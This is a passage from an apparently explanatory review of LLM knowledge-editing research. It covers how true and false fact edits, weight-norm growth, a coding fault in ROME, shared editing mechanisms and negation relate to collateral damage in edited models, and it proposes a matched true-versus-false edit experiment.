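The choice of facts could lower locality too. A model that gets one fact about a subject wrong may have low confidence in others, and an edit can easily change answers that have only a small margin over the alternatives. Huang and colleagues verify that each original answer is wrong, but do not separate guesses from outdated facts that the model predicts with high confidence. The benchmark may therefore mix corrections that fill a gap with ones that contradict stored knowledge.

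### Half a million real changes

WikiBigEdit tests true updates on a much larger scale. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into 506,035 question-answer pairs, split into eight batches. Many pairs concern recent events, but others concern old facts newly added or revised, such as the identity of Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor.

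On Llama 2 7B, ROME, MEMIT and a variant of ROME collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE, which stores its weight adjustments separately, avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell to the level of the unedited model over the first 10,000 updates. True updates alone can ruin a model, although a long series of edits can do that whatever facts they insert. These results show accuracy on the updates themselves, so they don't directly measure the loss of untargeted facts.

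Thede and colleagues do report accuracy on untargeted facts for LoRA. They paired each update with a question about a similar subject and relation but a different object. The table gives percent accuracy on these questions, averaged over the eight batches. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and adds the two most similar stored updates to the prompt.

| Model | Before updates | LoRA | LoRA with merging | Retrieval |
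|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.6 | 46.1 | 58.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9 | 46.0 | 58.2 | 56.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0 | 21.4 | 54.7 | 57.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 40.9 | 38.4 | 53.3 | 49.3 |
| xGen 7B | 40.5 | 36.5 | 53.7 | 51.4 |

Plain LoRA lowered accuracy by one to four points in four of the models, and by nearly 27 in Mistral. These averages understate the final damage, because performance declined as updates accumulated. With merging, every model improved by 7 to 13 points. After each batch, the researchers averaged the model's earlier weights with the newly trained ones, giving the earlier weights three-quarters of the total, so only a quarter of each batch's change remained. Both methods used the same facts, so the way the training changed the weights determined whether accuracy fell or rose.

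Updates improved answers they weren't meant to change. Retrieval had a similar effect without altering the model, so the untargeted questions probably become easier when a model has seen similar true facts. This complicates any comparison with false edits, because a model could forget 100 facts, gain 200 and end up with a better score. Flip rates would show the losses, but Thede and colleagues report only net accuracy.

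Before any updates, models were more accurate on questions about entities that appear often in training text, but accuracy was not consistently related to the entities' Wikipedia page views. RippleEdits selects its popular subjects by page views, which may be a poor guide to how well a model knows them.

### A matched comparison of true and false edits

None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of truth, because their true and false edits concern different facts. This is partly unavoidable, since a false edit to a fact the model already has right has no true counterpart. Even Nishi and colleagues, who made both kinds of edit in their artificial world, did not match the corrections and falsehoods by distance. A fair comparison has to start with questions the model gets wrong, so that the wrong answer can be replaced with either the truth or another falsehood.

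The experiment could work as follows.

1. Take an error that the model makes consistently across several wordings of the question. HalluEditBench would be a good source.
2. Find a false answer of the same type and length as the true one, to which the model gives the same probability. For OpenAI's chief scientist, this might be a researcher who never held the post but whom the model considers as likely as Pachocki. Both edits then have the same subject, relation and old answer.
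3. Make each edit in a fresh copy of the model with the same method, stopping when the new answer reaches a set probability. Record the number of steps and the size of the weight change.
4. Test both copies on the same questions, all of which the original model answered correctly. Leave out any question whose answer should change, or becomes debatable, under either edit.
5. Repeat the test with a much less probable false answer.

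If the true answer and the equally probable false one do the same damage, while the improbable one does more, improbability would better explain why false edits often look harmful. If the true answer does less damage than the equally probable false one, truth matters in some way that the model's initial probability doesn't capture. Truth can't affect the edit directly, but a true answer may fit better with other facts stored in the model. For example, the model might already associate Pachocki with a senior role in AI research. Researchers could test this by also matching the two answers on how well they agree with those facts.

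The experiment would need many pairs because damage varies a lot between edits. If the difference in flip rate within a pair had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 400 pairs would give a standard error of 1.5 points. HalluEditBench has about 2,000 errors per model, which should be enough even if many have no suitable false match. Repeating the experiment on facts that changed after a model's training would test whether the result also holds for outdated answers the model gives confidently.

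## Damage that occurs whatever fact is edited

The editing procedure may cause the damage, whatever fact is edited. Some facts might seem harmful only because they happen to trigger a problem in the procedure, such as a fault in the code. If so, a matched comparison of true and false edits might find no difference in damage between them. Damage should instead depend on the number of edits, the method and its settings, and a better procedure should prevent it even when the facts stay the same.

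### More edits, less ability

Gu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and Llama 2 7B with randomly chosen zsRE facts, then tested the models on eight tasks unrelated to the edits. When they made edits one after another with ROME, scores fluctuated but drifted downwards. When they edited in batches with MEND and MEMIT, scores mostly fell as the batch grew. KN (Knowledge Neurons), which alters individual neurons, did the most damage. A single KN edit cut LLaMA-1's scores on all eight tasks to nearly zero.

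The researchers blame the size of the weight changes, which they measured in the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits.

| Edits | Sum of absolute changes | Weights that changed by over 7.7% | Weights that changed by over 17.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,247 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

Fifteen edits moved the weights about seven times as far as one edit did, so the changes partly cancelled out. Even so, more than half the weights in the layer had changed by over 17.1%.

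These figures show only that weight changes and damage grow together. Better evidence comes from RECT, a remedy that keeps the 40% of each update with the largest relative changes and discards the rest. Edits kept over 94% of their success, and the models did better on most tasks, though not on sentiment analysis. The facts were the same with and without RECT, so the improvement must come from the smaller update. It is less clear which part of an update causes the harm, because Sun and colleagues reduced spillover by undoing the largest changes, while RECT discards the smallest. The two studies used different training methods and measured different kinds of damage, so both could be right.

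In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested more methods and longer sequences of edits. Under most methods, Llama 2 7B kept its general abilities for fewer than 20 edits. KN ruined the model within ten edits, while under PMET its scores held steady after hundreds. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Larger models declined more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT. Scores for mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge fell to a similar extent, which suggests that the models deteriorated as a whole.

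Neither paper compares different kinds of fact, so their averages would look the same whether every edit did a little harm or a few edits did most of it. Clemente and colleagues' model lost most of its old facts after only ten edits with contradicting facts, so the number of edits can't be all that determines the damage.

### How the weights grow

Over long sequences of edits, the edited weights get larger, as measured by the norm of the weight matrix. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrices in GPT-2 XL always rose under all four types of editing method tested, while the norms of the other layers stayed constant.

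In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) explain why a growing norm in the edited matrix helps an edit succeed. A matrix with a larger norm produces a larger output, so the edited layer contributes more to the model's answer relative to the other layers. They call this "importance hacking". Their method, ENCORE, stops the search for each new value early and limits the norm's growth. With it, they made 10,000 edits in sequence without any loss on general tasks.

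The growth can also compound. According to *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, earlier edits increase the matrix's norm, which leads the editor to use larger values for later edits, and writing those values increases the norm again. For example, 10,000 edits that each add 0.05% of the original norm make the norm at most 6 times as large, whereas 10,000 edits that each add 0.05% of the current norm make it 1.0005¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 148, times as large.

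The paper's remedy rescales each new value to a reference size taken from the original model, without changing the value's direction. This delayed the decline by a factor of more than four on average. It was also the only method tested that showed no clear degradation over the paper's full CounterFact sequence of 20,877 edits, made one at a time.

Growth in the norm might be a symptom of some other problem. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), the norm under one version of MEMIT surged at around 6,000 edits, just as the model's sentiment-analysis accuracy and the success of its edits fell sharply. That timing doesn't show which came first. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) restrains the norm indirectly, by protecting the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly. Rescaling is more direct evidence that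 size matters, because it changes the scale of each value without changing the requested fact. Some kind of control over scale seems common among methods that keep working over many edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that the long-sequence editing methods it examines all use the same normalisation step.

CounterFact edits are false by design, and many contradict something the model has stored. If a model can take more than 20,000 of them without clearly degrading, neither falsehood nor contradiction is enough to ruin it. But general benchmarks could miss the loss of many individual facts, so the edits may still have done damage.

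Two edits of equal size could still do different amounts of harm if one pushes the model's internal vectors in a more sensitive direction. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these vectors normally vary very little along some directions, so a small change along one of them is large compared with the normal signal. Repeated editing makes the problem worse. It is not yet known whether editing any particular kind of fact tends to push the model in these directions.

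### Single edits that break a model

A single edit can collapse a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used ROME to make each CounterFact edit in a fresh copy of a model, and counted the model as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences exceeded 1,000. Of about 21,900 edits, 77 collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama 2 7B.

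Standard tests can miss these collapses. After an edit changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275 and its accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell from 71% to 55%, close to chance. The edit still received a perfect locality score. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored zero for locality but did not otherwise harm the model.

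The dangerous edits were rare, but they often involved well-known entities. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of most of these edits was a single, common word at the start of the prompt, such as Minecraft or Canada. Anyone who compared these subjects with ordinary ones might have concluded that well-connected entities are dangerous to edit. Adding a true fact, that Elon Musk acquired Twitter, also ruined GPT-J.

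Yang and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write more false facts about well-known subjects with one-word names, again placing the subject at the start of the prompt. Of these 1,392 edits, each made alone with ROME, 469 (34%) broke GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.35% for CounterFact. But this set can't show which property was responsible, because every subject was both well known and a single word.

The choice of method also mattered. The researchers combined the dangerous edits for all three models into a set of 107, then made them in sequence in Llama 2 7B. For comparison, they made 107 ordinary edits in another copy of the model. Perplexity was 37 before editing, and the table shows what it was after the last edit.

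| Method | Ordinary edits | Dangerous edits |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 119 billion |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 |

The choice of facts made a very large difference under ROME and MEMIT but almost none under the other two methods, which ruined the model whichever facts were edited. The result for MEND, one of those two, is hard to reconcile with the findings of Li, Liu and colleagues. Their graphs show the same model surviving hundreds of MEND edits, although one passage in their paper lists MEND among the methods that degrade the model. They note that a method's settings can greatly affect the edited model, which may explain the disagreement.

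### The fault was in the keys

In a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues traced most of these collapses to an inconsistency in ROME's code. ROME's formula divides the weight change by a number calculated from the subject's key. The key should be an average over several prompts that place random text before the subject, but in one part of the calculation the code used a key computed with no text before the subject.

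When both keys are the same, the number that ROME's formula divides by is close to zero only if the key is tiny. Two different keys can be nearly perpendicular, which can bring the number close to zero however long they are. For example, suppose the averaged key is (1, 0), the other key is (0.01, 1) and the matrix C in the formula has no effect. The correct calculation divides by 1, but the faulty one divides by 0.01, which makes the weight change 100 times too large.

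In GPT-2 XL, the number the code divides by averaged 0.04 for the dangerous edits and 9.60 for ordinary ones. The rest of the formula differed much less (168.55 against 79.91). The edits were therefore dangerous because the code divided by far too small a number, not because these facts required an unusually large change.

The fault affected few subjects because the two keys are usually similar. But the first token in a prompt has nothing before it to attend to, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its key is very different from the keys of later tokens, so a one-word subject at the start of a prompt gets an unusual key. When the researchers put random text before the dangerous prompts, the subjects' keys looked normal again. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral automatically add a marker at the start of the input, so the subject is never the first token, but they also collapsed when the marker was removed.

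To confirm the cause, the researchers corrected the code to use the averaged key throughout. The table shows the highest perplexity in each group of single edits.

| Model | Before editing | Original code, dangerous edits | Original code, ordinary edits | Corrected code, dangerous edits | Corrected code, ordinary edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,084.7 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 70.3 |
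| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909.2 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 50.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.2 | 10,574.8 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 33.6 |

This is unusually good evidence because it varies the facts and the code separately. With the corrected code, the facts that had been dangerous to edit no longer were, although they were just as false and their subjects were just as famous.

The corrected code avoided the damage while still writing the edits into the weights. In GPT-2 XL, only 5% of the previously dangerous edits succeeded on the original prompts, but all of them succeeded when random text came before the test prompts, as it does when the code makes an edit. The edits rarely carried over to reworded prompts.

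In Llama 2, the dangerous subjects were names ending in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and the researchers don't know why. The same edits did no harm in the other models tested. The correction prevented the Llama 2 collapses too. The explanation doesn't cover MEMIT's collapse after the 107 dangerous edits were made in sequence, because MEMIT calculates its weight changes with a different equation.

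Results from ROME's original code therefore call for some caution. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) calls these single destructive edits "disabling edits" and shows that they cause a sudden collapse wherever they occur in a sequence. At the rate found in GPT-2 XL, a random sequence of 200 CounterFact edits has about an even chance of containing at least one, so a sudden collapse may come from a single prompt rather than accumulated damage. Disabling edits can't easily explain the gradual decline that Gu and colleagues found, because their edits came from zsRE, which produced none in the single-edit tests.

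The fault may also have affected the experiments in artificial worlds, where every subject is a single token that could come first in a prompt. It might have exaggerated the damage from ROME in the ring world, which is worth checking. But it probably doesn't explain why distant edits did more harm than near ones, since the pattern also appeared with MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit.

### One mask for many facts

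A coding error can make unrelated edits do similar harm. Holmov and colleagues present evidence for a more basic cause, which is that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a shared mechanism whatever fact they change.

They trained a mask, a list of weights to set to zero in an edited layer. They applied the same mask to thousands of edits and adjusted it until the models' original answers were again more likely than the edited ones, while removing as few weights as possible and keeping the models' other behaviour close to normal. If each edit relied on different weights, a mask trained on some edits should not reverse others.

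The table shows how many edits the mask reversed and how it affected perplexity. An edit counts as reversed if the original answer becomes more probable than the new one. All the edits came from CounterFact.

| Method and model | Weights removed | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Perplexity before edit / after edit / with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 17.8 / 44.5 / 25.7 |
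| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 9.5 / 9.6 / 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 7.4 / 8.1 / 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 17.8 / 17.9 / 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 9.5 / 10.8 / 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 7.4 / 7.7 / 7.7 |

The paper's summary gives the figure for unseen edits as over 70%, but the figure for ROME on Qwen is slightly lower. The unseen edits in the table used the same ten relations as the training edits. With ten new relations, the mask reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama, so part of what it learned may be specific to certain relations.

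Holmov and colleagues argue that the shared mechanism is excessive attention to the edited signal. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal. Later attention layers then picked up this signal, which outweighed the original answer even though the model still stored it. The mask removed the excess attention but left most of the later feed-forward activity unchanged.

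When the researchers applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the shared mechanism, which seems too strong because more than a third of the edits succeeded without it. The mask also deletes a tenth of the layer's weights, which could make editing harder for other reasons.

The same mechanism seems to cause some of the collateral damage. In GPT-2 XL, the mask undid much of the rise in perplexity caused by ROME, and after one edit it reduced perplexity from about 22 million to 55. But in Llama and in GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT, the mask made perplexity slightly worse, so the weights that sustain an edit don't always cause the damage.

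Developers probably can't avoid the shared mechanism by choosing a different fact to edit. But every edit in the experiment inserted a false fact, so the results don't show whether corrections or new facts use the same weights. The experiment also doesn't explain why the mask failed to reverse about a fifth to a third of unseen edits. Those edits might involve more distant answers or more confidently held facts, but the results are broken down only by relation.

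Edits that damage a model through the same mechanism can still do very different amounts of harm. The average ROME edit in GPT-2 XL raised perplexity to 44.5, but some raised it to hundreds or millions.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Whether a statement is true or contradicts another depends on the whole statement, but *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that current editing methods may barely take it into account and mostly link a subject to an answer.

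They edited models with either a statement or its negation, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". They asked the models to complete both the "is" and "is not" versions of the sentence. Edits that captured the meaning would make a model say "English" only when the prompt matched the edit. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which Llama 3 8B gave the edited answer after 2,000 MEMIT edits.

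| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On three of the four datasets, the word "not" made little difference. The exception was WikiCounterFact, where models edited with "is" rarely gave the new answer to an "is not" question. The paper therefore overstates its result when it says that all nine methods tested collapse entirely on all four datasets. Unedited language models can also struggle with negation, so a fair test would compare these scores with how often an unedited model completes "is not" with its original answer.

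The last column is the most relevant to whether an edit's content causes damage. Darrieux's mother tongue was French, so "is not English" is true and contradicts nothing the model should have stored. Yet edits of this form usually made the model give the negated answer. A true statement can therefore have nearly the same effect as a false one if it contains the same subject and answer.

The researchers also tested whether edited models would label the new fact true or false. With MEMIT on Qwen 2.5 7B, 93.4% of CounterFact edits succeeded on the usual test, but the model labelled only 37.3% of the new facts true, less than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. This fits Holmov and colleagues' view that editing suppresses the original knowledge without erasing it.

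These tests measure the edited fact, not damage to other facts. However, a matched comparison of true and false edits could use the paired statements, because they share a subject, relation and answer but differ in truth.

### Can both explanations be right?

There is strong evidence that the editing procedure causes much of the damage. Correcting a few lines of code made it safe to edit facts that had previously damaged models, and limiting the size of updates let models withstand thousands more edits. Anyone who claims that certain facts are inherently destructive has to explain why changing the procedure can remove so much of the harm.

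But an edit's content can affect the damage even if that effect depends on the editing procedure. Distant edits in the ring world and improbable texts in Sun and colleagues' experiments did more harm even when the procedure stayed the same. Both results are compatible with a shared mechanism if an edit's content determines how strongly it activates that mechanism.

The rescaling method in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* could be used to test this. Researchers could repeat the ring-world edits with each new value rescaled to the same size, and check that the resulting weight changes are similar in size. If distant edits then did no more harm than near ones, content would matter mainly because it determines the size of the change. If they still did more harm, the direction of the change would probably matter too, and limiting its size would not be enough to make every fact safe to edit.
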